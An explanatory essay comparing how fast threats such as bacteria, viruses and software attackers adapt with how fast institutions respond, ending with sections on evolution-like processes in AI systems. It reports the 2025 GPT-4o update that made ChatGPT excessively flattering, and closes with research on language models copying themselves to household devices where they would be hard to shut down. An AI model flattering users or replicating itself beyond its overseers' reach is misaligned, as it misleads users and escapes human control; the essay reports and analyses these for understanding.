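Leon, D'Alton and colleagues tested this in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) by putting an active copy of *citT* into the original strain and into strains from many points in the population's history. They then competed each altered strain against an otherwise identical one. The table gives average results for strains close to the lineage that eventually used citrate.

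| Strains | Effect of active *citT* on fitness |
|---|---|
| Original and early strains | +1.7 per cent |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4 per cent |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4 per cent |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4 per cent |

The valley therefore existed for only part of the time. Early on, the first step was probably slightly useful, but clonal interference would have eliminated it because many other mutations improved growth on glucose by more. Some of the mutations that did spread made active *citT* harmful, and later mutations reversed this. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes the reversal to bacteria adapting to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. By 29,000 generations, adaptation had slowed so much that a gain of 2.4 per cent was better than most of those still available.

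A mutation in the gene *nadR* may have made *citT* harmful. All 12 populations have acquired mutations in *nadR*, so *citT* may have become harmful in more than one of them.

The ability to use citrate can evolve much faster under other conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol and a transfer once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate. The first step took as few as 12 generations, and the improvements that followed came within 100. Lenski's original strain also evolved the ability in nine weeks, in one case in a medium equivalent to the one he used.

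In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) suggest why the weekly schedule made such a difference. Duplications of the citrate genes are common, but a cell loses them about once in 100 generations, and they can slow growth on glucose. Lenski's flasks get fresh glucose every day, so these duplications tend to disappear before further mutations can improve on them. On this view, the bacteria needed no preparatory mutations.

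Leon and colleagues reply that during a long period without other food, even a slight ability to use citrate is better than none, whatever its effect on growth with glucose. Mutations that improve the use of glucose also no longer compete with it. This would remove the valley, so the quick results do not show that preparatory mutations were irrelevant in Lenski's flasks.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, point out that a gene needed to switch on *dctA* is broken in Lenski's bacteria but works in K-12, another common laboratory strain. Lenski's bacteria therefore needed an additional mutation. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of getting both changes at about 1 in 10¹⁴, and say the experiment had produced roughly 10¹⁴ cells by then.

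But multiplying the two chances is misleading, because cells with the first change can reproduce before the second occurs. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the nine-week result for Lenski's strain, which involved far fewer than 10¹⁴ cells.

The dispute over preparatory mutations is unresolved, but a change in feeding clearly cut the wait from 15 years to nine weeks. So if a trait doesn't evolve over thousands of generations in one environment, that is only weak evidence that it would take as long to evolve in another.

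### Mutators and bursts of mutation

A higher mutation rate helps more when an adaptation needs several mutations than when it needs one, because it speeds up each required mutation. A tenfold increase in the rate shortens the wait for a single mutation tenfold. It shortens the wait for a pair about 32-fold if the first mutation alone is neutral, and 100-fold if it is harmful.

Bacteria sometimes evolve higher mutation rates. Half of Lenski's populations became mutators, which mutate much more often than normal, yet Lenski reports that their fitness rose only slightly faster than in the others. Several later evolved lower mutation rates again, because mutators also produce more offspring with harmful mutations.

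Mutations can also come in bursts. Graser, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, simulated 50 cells in which one mutation halved fitness but a second raised it to 1.5 times the starting level. With the same expected number of mutations, the cells completed 3.55 times as many two-step adaptations when the mutations came in bursts. When the first mutation was slightly beneficial instead, bursts increased the number by only 15 per cent.

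Bursts help because the second mutation is more likely to arise before the first disappears. Suppose mutations occur only a fraction 1/*k* of the time, but *k* times as often during those periods. Pairs arise about *k*² times as often during a burst, which makes them about *k* times as common overall. For adaptations that need three mutations, the overall increase is about *k*². Graser and colleagues calculated that, if the intermediates were 2 per cent worse, 50-fold bursts would make two-step adaptations 49 times as frequent and three-step ones about 2,440 times as frequent. These figures apply when the average mutation rate is very low, and the benefit shrinks as that rate rises.

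Bursts also have drawbacks. In a second simulation, a population of 20 cells adapted to a landscape that changed at regular intervals. Moderate bursts gave the highest average fitness. Stronger bursts pushed the cells off peaks they had already reached, while the low mutation rate between bursts delayed useful single mutations.

The group looked for the same effect in patients' tumours. Some cancers have many mutations from APOBEC enzymes, which edit DNA and are known to act in bursts. To judge how often valley crossing had happened, the group looked for genes that normally suppress tumours and had at least two disabling mutations. Tumours with signs of APOBEC activity had patterns consistent with more frequent crossing. The evidence is indirect, because APOBEC enzymes might also be unusually likely to cause the kinds of mutation that disable these genes.

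### Acquiring finished genes

Bacteria can sometimes avoid a valley by acquiring genes from other bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Viruses can carry the DNA from one cell to another, as can small rings of DNA called plasmids. The recipient gets the finished combination of mutations without passing through the intermediates.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues used a virus to transfer the ability to use citrate from a strain that had evolved it to an ordinary K-12 strain. The K-12 strain could then use citrate even though its ancestors had not adapted to it.

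Gene transfer also changes which population size matters. If bacteria can exchange a gene, the difficult combination has to arise only once in any of the populations that share it, and the others can then acquire it by transfer. Lenski's bacteria cannot exchange genes, so the population in each flask has to evolve the ability to use citrate independently. Malaria parasites do not acquire drug resistance by this kind of transfer either, although they can recombine their genes when they reproduce sexually in a mosquito.

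### When smaller populations reach higher peaks

A rugged landscape has many peaks separated by valleys. Large populations often got stuck in simulations by Handel and Rozen, who compared populations of 100, 10,000 and a million bacteria. They ran each size 100 times on each of 50 landscapes. On the most rugged kind of landscape, every mutation changed the effects of all the others.

The populations of 10,000 ended up fitter than those of a million in about 22 per cent of runs, ranging from 2 to 54 per cent depending on the landscape. The populations of 100 beat the largest in only 0.3 per cent of runs, mainly because they were still far from any peak when the simulations ended. On nearly smooth landscapes, the populations of 10,000 lost their advantage.

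In Handel and Rozen's simulations, the largest populations usually took the best single step available, even when it led to a low peak. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) helps reconcile this with the finding that large populations cross valleys more easily. In its model, populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take an immediate improvement that leads to a dead end, while smaller and larger ones are more likely to cross a valley. Handel and Rozen's populations of a million may have been intermediate in this sense, large enough to find the best single step but too small to cross valleys often.

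Dividing a large population into small, loosely connected groups can combine some of the advantages of large and small populations. Bitbol and Schwab (2014) found in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* that this can speed up valley crossing considerably, but only if each group is small enough for the intermediate genotype to take it over by chance. The first group to cross can spread the better combination to the others through migration.

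## How long human institutions take to respond

The argument from slowness compares how fast a threat can adapt, which is the subject of population genetics, with how long institutions take to respond. The response has four stages. Somebody has to recognise the threat (detection), people with the necessary authority have to choose what to do about it (decision), and a countermeasure has to be made and tested (development) and then delivered to enough people, farms or computers to matter (deployment).

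The stages can overlap. Vaccine makers, for instance, sometimes produce millions of doses before they know whether the vaccine works, and accept that they may have to throw them away. The slowest stage varies from case to case, so a discovery that shortens one stage may hardly change the total response time.

### What a delay costs

A threat that spreads freely doubles at regular intervals. If its doubling time is *d*, a delay multiplies its size by

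2^(delay/*d*)

With a doubling time of three days, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings, or growth of about a thousandfold. The table gives the growth for other delays and doubling times.

| Doubling time | 7-day delay | 30-day delay | 100-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 1,024 times | 11 billion times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 20 times | 20,000 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
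| 1 year | 1.01 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |

No human infection can grow 11-billion-fold, because there are only about 8 billion people. Growth slows as a disease runs out of people to infect, so the formula works only while most people are still susceptible.

Ten days lost in detecting a problem and 20 in deciding what to do delay the response as much as 30 days lost in a factory. A day saved at any stage helps equally, and the easiest to save may be a day of paperwork.

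The formula also gives how long a threat takes to overwhelm a response of fixed capacity. If health workers can trace and isolate 1,000 cases, an outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every three days exceeds their capacity after 30 days. Hiring enough people to handle 2,000 cases delays that by only three days.

Slowing the growth buys much more. If each infected person infects *R* others and a generation of infection lasts *T* days, the doubling time is roughly

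*d* = *T* × ln 2/ln *R*

With a five-day generation and *R* = 3, infections double about every three days. If people cut their contacts until *R* is 1.1, the doubling time becomes 36 days, and infections grow less than sevenfold during a 100-day wait for a vaccine.

A delay can do less harm than the early doubling time implies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 per cent of them. Infections had been doubling every three or four days. At that rate they would have grown about fourfold in a week, and the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 75 per cent of the deaths. The modelled 48 per cent implies only about one doubling in that week, probably because many people had already begun to stay at home.

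The formula leaves out the harm of acting on a false alarm. In early 1976 soldiers in New Jersey caught a new swine influenza, and by December the US government had vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The government stopped the program after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Institutions spend some of their decision-making time trying to avoid such mistakes.

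### A vaccine in eleven months, and an update in nine

Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December. The previous fastest new vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

Designing the vaccines faster would have made almost no difference to the date. Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Trials took most of the remaining time. The companies gave tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a dummy injection, then had to wait until enough of them fell ill to compare the two groups. The US regulator, the FDA, also wanted about two months of safety data.

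By early December 2020, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths from COVID-19. In much of the world, deploying vaccines then took longer than developing them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The Omicron variant tested how quickly institutions could update a vaccine that they already had.

| Date | Event | Days since first report |
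|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | South Africa reports the variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 0 |
| 26 November 2021 | WHO names it Omicron and classes it as a variant of concern | 2 |
| 30 June 2022 | The FDA asks manufacturers to adapt boosters to the BA.4 and BA.5 forms of Omicron | 218 |
| 31 August 2022 | The FDA authorises the adapted boosters | 280 |

Detection was quick, and the last step took nine weeks, which is also CEPI's figure for Moderna's update. The seven months in between were mostly spent deciding what to do, although manufacturers also used them to test boosters against BA.1, the first form of Omicron to spread widely. The FDA relied partly on those trials when it authorised the later version, so the last step would have taken longer without them.

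Omicron needed only about five weeks to replace Delta in England, so the adapted boosters came too late for the first wave. By then they had to target later variants, so the version that the FDA (2022) authorised combined material from the original strain with a component common to BA.4 and BA.5. By late November 2022, two descendants of BA.5 caused most US infections. The boosters still gave some extra protection against serious illness, but only about 17 per cent of Americans ever had one.

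### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. An independent secretariat, IPPS, tracks progress, and its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany and France, had cut their funding for international health and research, and many candidate drugs had not got beyond early development.

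An outbreak tested the system four months later. Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness on 5 May 2026, and that confirming the cause took ten more days. The cause was Bundibugyo, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, which had no licensed vaccine or treatment. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) reports a critical gap in detection involving GeneXpert, a widely used testing system whose standard Ebola test targets the Zaire species.

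WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, which started the 100-day clock. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) records what had been done when the 100 days ended on 25 August. A trial of two treatments had enrolled 200 patients within 14 weeks, faster than any earlier randomised trial of Ebola treatments. Two vaccines had entered Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety in small groups. The larger trial required to test whether they work was still in preparation.

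That missed the target but was faster than in earlier outbreaks. CEPI estimates that it took three months for WHO to learn of the first case of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. The delay was one month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo. The first volunteers received the two vaccines about 12 and 13 weeks after the first report to WHO.

CEPI's account also shows which steps were fast and which were slow. The Serum Institute of India needed only two weeks to make trial doses once it had the materials, but laboratories that already had samples from Ebola survivors lost time arranging to move them across borders. In May, WHO's advisers did not make Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the Zaire species, a priority for a trial. They made it a priority on 31 July, because new data suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had received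 a first shipment by day 100.

CEPI concludes that speed depends on what is already in place on day 1. The vaccine makers could adapt designs and methods from earlier work on related viruses, and would have been much slower without them. Even a vaccine delivered in 100 days would arrive after most infections had happened if cases doubled every three days, unless other measures slowed the spread first.

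### Choosing the flu vaccine before the season

With seasonal influenza, institutions choose the vaccine strains before they detect the variant that will spread. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the northern hemisphere's vaccine, so WHO recommends strains in February and has to predict which ones will be common the following winter. The prediction can fail because influenza drifts, meaning that small changes in its surface proteins accumulate and make existing antibodies less effective.

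According to *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a drifted form of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, in June 2025. WHO had chosen the strains for the 2025–26 vaccine four months earlier. Subclade K then made up 93 per cent of the H3N2 viruses that US laboratories analysed in detail. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* reports that vaccinated people's antibodies were about 1.6 times weaker against subclade K than against the strain in the vaccine.

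Drift weakened the vaccine's protection but did not eliminate it. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (2026) found that the vaccine cut the risk of influenza A in Europe by 25 to 45 per cent across all ages, much as in other seasons, and by up to 72 per cent in children. In the United States, protection was lower than in the previous two seasons but in line with the seven before those, according to IZ Summit Partners (2026).

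Vaccine deployment was arguably a bigger weakness than the choice of strain, because only about half of Americans had received the vaccine by late February 2026. The season caused an estimated 22,000 to 74,000 US deaths. Antiviral drugs remained a second defence despite the drift, since all 1,729 H3N2 viruses that laboratories tested were sensitive to them.

### Years for a new antibiotic

A new antibiotic usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients. Researchers have to find a compound that kills bacteria without harming people and then take it through three phases of trials. Few companies try, because doctors keep good new antibiotics in reserve, which keeps sales low. WHO counted 13 new antibiotics between July 2017 and 2024, only two of which belonged to a new chemical class.

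Bacteria can respond much faster. The CDC lists the year each drug became available and the year resistance to it was first identified. Daptomycin became available in 2003, and resistant *Staphylococcus* was identified in 2004. Ceftazidime-avibactam became available in 2015, and resistance to it was identified the same year. But vancomycin became available in 1958, and the first resistant bacteria on the list date from 1988.

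After the first resistant case, resistance still has to spread, and most patients may respond to the drug for many years. Medicine has relied on that interval and on having several drugs to choose from, rather than on replacing each drug as quickly as resistance can arise.

### Software flaws and a faulty update

Computer break-ins are a useful case because attackers and defenders both leave dated records, although the attackers plan ahead and so do not adapt blindly. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it issues a patch, which users then have to install. Security researchers measure the "time to exploit" from the patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw.

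That time fell from an average of 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it was about minus seven days in 2025, which means attacks began, on average, about a week before a patch existed. In July 2025, for example, at least two groups were already exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint when the patch came out, and at least three more exploited it afterwards.

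Defenders became slower over the same period. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to install a patch grew by 11 days in a year. Attackers used unpatched flaws to get in in 31 per cent of the breaches that the telecoms company Verizon studied between November 2024 and October 2025. Such flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's reports, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

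These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers find. A few attacks that began long before a patch can also sharply lower the mean. But even if the typical attack came a few days after the patch, most organisations would still install it too late.

A company that runs its own software can act much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be excessively flattering and agreeable. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

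OpenAI could do this because the model ran on computers it controlled and it had kept the old version. Nobody can withdraw a model this way once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public and people run copies on their own machines. The speed also depended on users noticing the flattery, and a fault that was harder to see could have lasted much longer. OpenAI later wrote that some of its testers had found the update slightly off before the release, but that its formal tests, which did not measure flattery, looked good.

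### Laws and the pacing problem

Laws take longer than any of these responses except a new antibiotic. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that helps explain why. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong, as OpenAI's update was.

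In a 2011 book, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues called the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the "pacing problem". Marchant sees two causes. Lawmakers tend to write rules for existing technology, so the rules go out of date, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates both. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were not due to apply until 2 August 2026.

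Those requirements were then postponed, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of another product. Unless they are postponed again, the requirements will therefore apply between six and a half and seven and a half years after the law was proposed.

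The amendment itself passed quickly. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU can evidently pass a narrow rule within about a year when its members agree.

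The US Congress has not yet passed any of the main proposals for the most advanced AI. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was formally introduced in July 2026, seven weeks after its draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress. But on 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

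Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, a delay that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day the draft appeared, those measures would not have started until June 2028.

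An exception is the emergency power to halt a dangerous model, which the US Commerce Secretary would have almost immediately. The sponsors limit it to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A standing power works somewhat like a stockpiled vaccine, because legislators do the slow work beforehand. Somebody would still have to detect the danger in time.

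Legislative dates can overstate or understate how long institutions take to respond. Companies often change their products before a law applies to them, but a law may also take years after it applies to affect what companies do.

### Was it slowness that protected people?

History does not fit the argument from slowness well. If people have kept up with pathogens because pathogens adapt slowly, slow threats should generally have been manageable and fast ones disastrous.

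HIV spread slowly. Its main form began circulating in people around 1920, by genetic estimates, but people usually carry HIV for years before they fall ill, so it spread undetected for about 60 years. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and effective drug combinations arrived in 1996. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people.

Health authorities also had plenty of warning that malaria was becoming resistant to chloroquine. Resistance arose in South-East Asia and South America in the late 1950s and reached East Africa about 20 years later. WHO did not recommend a general switch to combinations based on another drug, artemisinin, until 2001. Jean-François Trape and colleagues (1998) followed children in three areas of Senegal and found that the risk of dying of malaria rose 2.1- to 5.5-fold after resistance appeared. Cheap drugs were hard to give up because the replacements cost much more.

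SARS, a relative of COVID-19, moved much faster, and people stopped it. The first cases occurred in China in November 2002. WHO issued a global alert in March 2003 and announced in July that the outbreak was over, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. No vaccine or specific drug existed, but isolating patients worked because they were most infectious after they had become visibly ill.

In the model that Christophe Fraser and colleagues (2004) present in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, the success of isolation and contact tracing depends as much on the share of transmission that happens before symptoms as on how infectious the disease is. That share was low for SARS and high for COVID-19, so these measures stopped SARS but only slowed COVID-19. Because a pathogen has to get from one host to the next, health workers can fight it by blocking transmission, even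 if they don't know how to cure the disease.

Immunity also slows an epidemic, because as people recover, an infected person meets fewer who can still catch the disease. If each case would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, growth stops once a fraction 1 − 1/*R* is immune, which is two-thirds for *R* = 3. This limits the size of an epidemic even if no institution acts, but only after a great many people have been ill, and a variant that evades immunity can start the growth again.

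The immune system also adapts blindly. When B cells, the cells that make antibodies, meet a new pathogen, they multiply, and their antibody genes mutate at up to a million times the normal rate. The body keeps the cells whose antibodies bind best. This takes days to weeks, so part of the human response has a generation time comparable to the pathogen's and requires nobody to make a decision.

Resistance also often puts microbes at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. After Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, susceptible malaria parasites gradually replaced resistant ones. When Miriam Laufer and colleagues (2006) treated 80 Malawian children with the drug 12 years later, it cured 79 of them. But the disadvantage may be too small to make resistance decline, or further mutations may remove it. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamide antibiotics by about 97 per cent in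 the 1990s, yet Virve Enne and colleagues (2001) found that 40 per cent of *E. coli* were resistant to them in 1991 and 46 per cent in 1999.

Preparing a defense in advance may slow adaptation more than anything else. The measles vaccine descends from a virus that researchers took from a patient in 1954. It still works, although measles mutates about as fast as other viruses of its type and infects millions of people a year. David Kennedy and Andrew Read (2017) give two reasons in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* The first is that a drug usually acts on a pathogen after it has multiplied enormously inside the patient, when resistant mutants are likely to exist, while a vaccinated person's immune system acts when only a few copies have arrived. The second is that the immune system attacks the pathogen at many points at once, so a mutant that changes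 one of them gains little.

In population genetics terms, an early vaccine reduces the pathogen's mutation supply and puts a fitness valley in its way. Both slow adaptation, so slowness is part of the explanation after all, but here it is partly a result of human action and would not exist without it.

People also sometimes do depend on a pathogen's natural pace. Derek Smith and colleagues (2004) mapped how H3N2 influenza changed between 1968 and 2003 and found that a new type replaced the old one every 3.3 years on average. A vaccine that WHO updates once a year can roughly keep up. If the virus changed this much every six months, the strains chosen in February would usually be out of date by the following winter.

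## What counts as variation, population and generation in AI systems

The formulas for the speed of adaptation need a population size (*N*), a rate of useful mutations (*U*), the advantage those mutations give (*s*) and a generation time. It is clear what to count in a flask of bacteria but less clear in AI systems, because people use the word "evolution" for three different processes in AI.

In parallel search, many identical copies of a model work on the same problem. In developer-run selection, people set a test, and they or their software make new versions from existing ones that do well on it. In unsupervised replication, programs copy themselves and nobody chooses between them, so a version becomes common only if it is good at getting copied.

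Identical copies of an AI system do not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they have no inherited differences. Developer-run selection involves inherited differences, but it is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection in the wild, since a breeder decides which dogs have puppies and can stop at any time. Unsupervised replication is closer to the way bacteria and viruses multiply.

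| Quantity | Parallel search | Developer-run selection | Unsupervised replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size, *N* | Number of copies at work, though they count for fewer | Number of versions available as parents | Number of copies running |
| Useful mutation rate, *U* | Zero | Share of new versions that do better on the test | Share of new copies with an inherited change that helps them copy |
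| Advantage, *s* | None | How much more often a better score makes a version a parent | Difference in copying rate |
| Generation time | None | Time to make and test a new version | Time a copy takes to produce another |

One project can combine these processes. Developers might use thousands of parallel copies to test a single new version, for example.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. An agent here is a copy of a language model that works through many steps without a person prompting each one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write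 and check it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. In the first 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents pursued different approaches, and how the system consolidated their insights and passed them between groups. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour. Written work accumulated, but the agents themselves did not evolve. An agent with a good idea did not leave more descendants than the others, and its copy of the model did not pass on any change.

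Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, argue that this search resembles evolution because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed on the knowledge gained. The comparison is fair if the population consists of ideas for a proof, since those varied and some survived. But the ideas came from a model that already had extensive mathematical knowledge, and the agents and the people directing them could judge an approach before anyone had completed a proof with it, which blind adaptation cannot do. The effort was therefore a directed search, and putting *N* = 10,000 into the waiting-time formula would be a mistake.

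OpenAI executives said it also cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The model wrote 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) across all the problems OpenAI tried. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of the tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price, or $650 per agent.

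### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system started with one coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files, and then repeated the following steps.

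1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it has lost the basic ability to edit code, the system discards it.
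5. Agents that pass attempt 50 more tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest go on to a total of 200.
6. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model never changed. The agents inherited the code around it, including the tools and the way of working. Most of the useful changes would be familiar to a programmer. One let the agent view part of a file instead of always opening the whole file, and another made it attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

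Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and the full system outperformed both. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the offspring never improved the process of making them. This version's gains came early and then tapered off. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder.

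The archive also made it easier to cross a fitness valley. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. The archive kept such agents indefinitely, so a later change could still make them useful, whereas selection in a flask would have begun removing them as soon as they appeared.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. With two agents in progress at once, each agent took about eight hours to make and test. That is close to the ten hours a coronavirus takes to spread from one cell to the next, but the archive never held more than 81 agents.

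People kept control of selection, because the researchers chose the tests and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. The agents also ran in isolated environments with time limits.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves solutions to a particular problem instead of evolving the agent. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and a computer runs and scores each new version. A database keeps a varied selection of good versions as starting points for further changes.

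AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another discovery cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which slightly sped up the production of the models that propose AlphaEvolve's variants.

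The Darwin Gödel Machine has many successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does as well as by its own score. A mediocre agent can still rate well if it is easy to improve. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned across lineages. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

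Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent from two later systems on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Both used different language models from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so better selection may explain only part of the gain. Changing the model alone can make a considerable difference. When Zhang and colleagues ran their best agent's code with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent without further evolution.

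### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known early example of unsupervised replication. He wrote a program of 80 instructions whose only function was to copy itself, and put it in the memory of a simulated computer. Errors occasionally altered a copy. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones. Ray set these conditions but did not score the programs or choose between them.

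Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Before long, a 45-instruction program appeared that lacked copying code and used its neighbours' code instead. Ray called such programs parasites. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by others that exploited them. Some runs eventually produced self-copying programs of just 22 instructions.

Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, and a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. Ray therefore had to add errors to Tierra on purpose and design a programming language in which altered programs would often still work. Tierra did not keep producing novelty at its early rate. Research on "open-endedness", which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* traces to artificial life, still aims to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution.

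A language model that copied itself to other people's computers would be a more worrying replicator. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between cheap household devices. The researchers expect that such a replicator might spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

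With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become a million in about two months, given enough vulnerable devices. But nobody has observed such a replicator in the wild. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers treat their success rate as an upper limit and their timing as a rough estimate.

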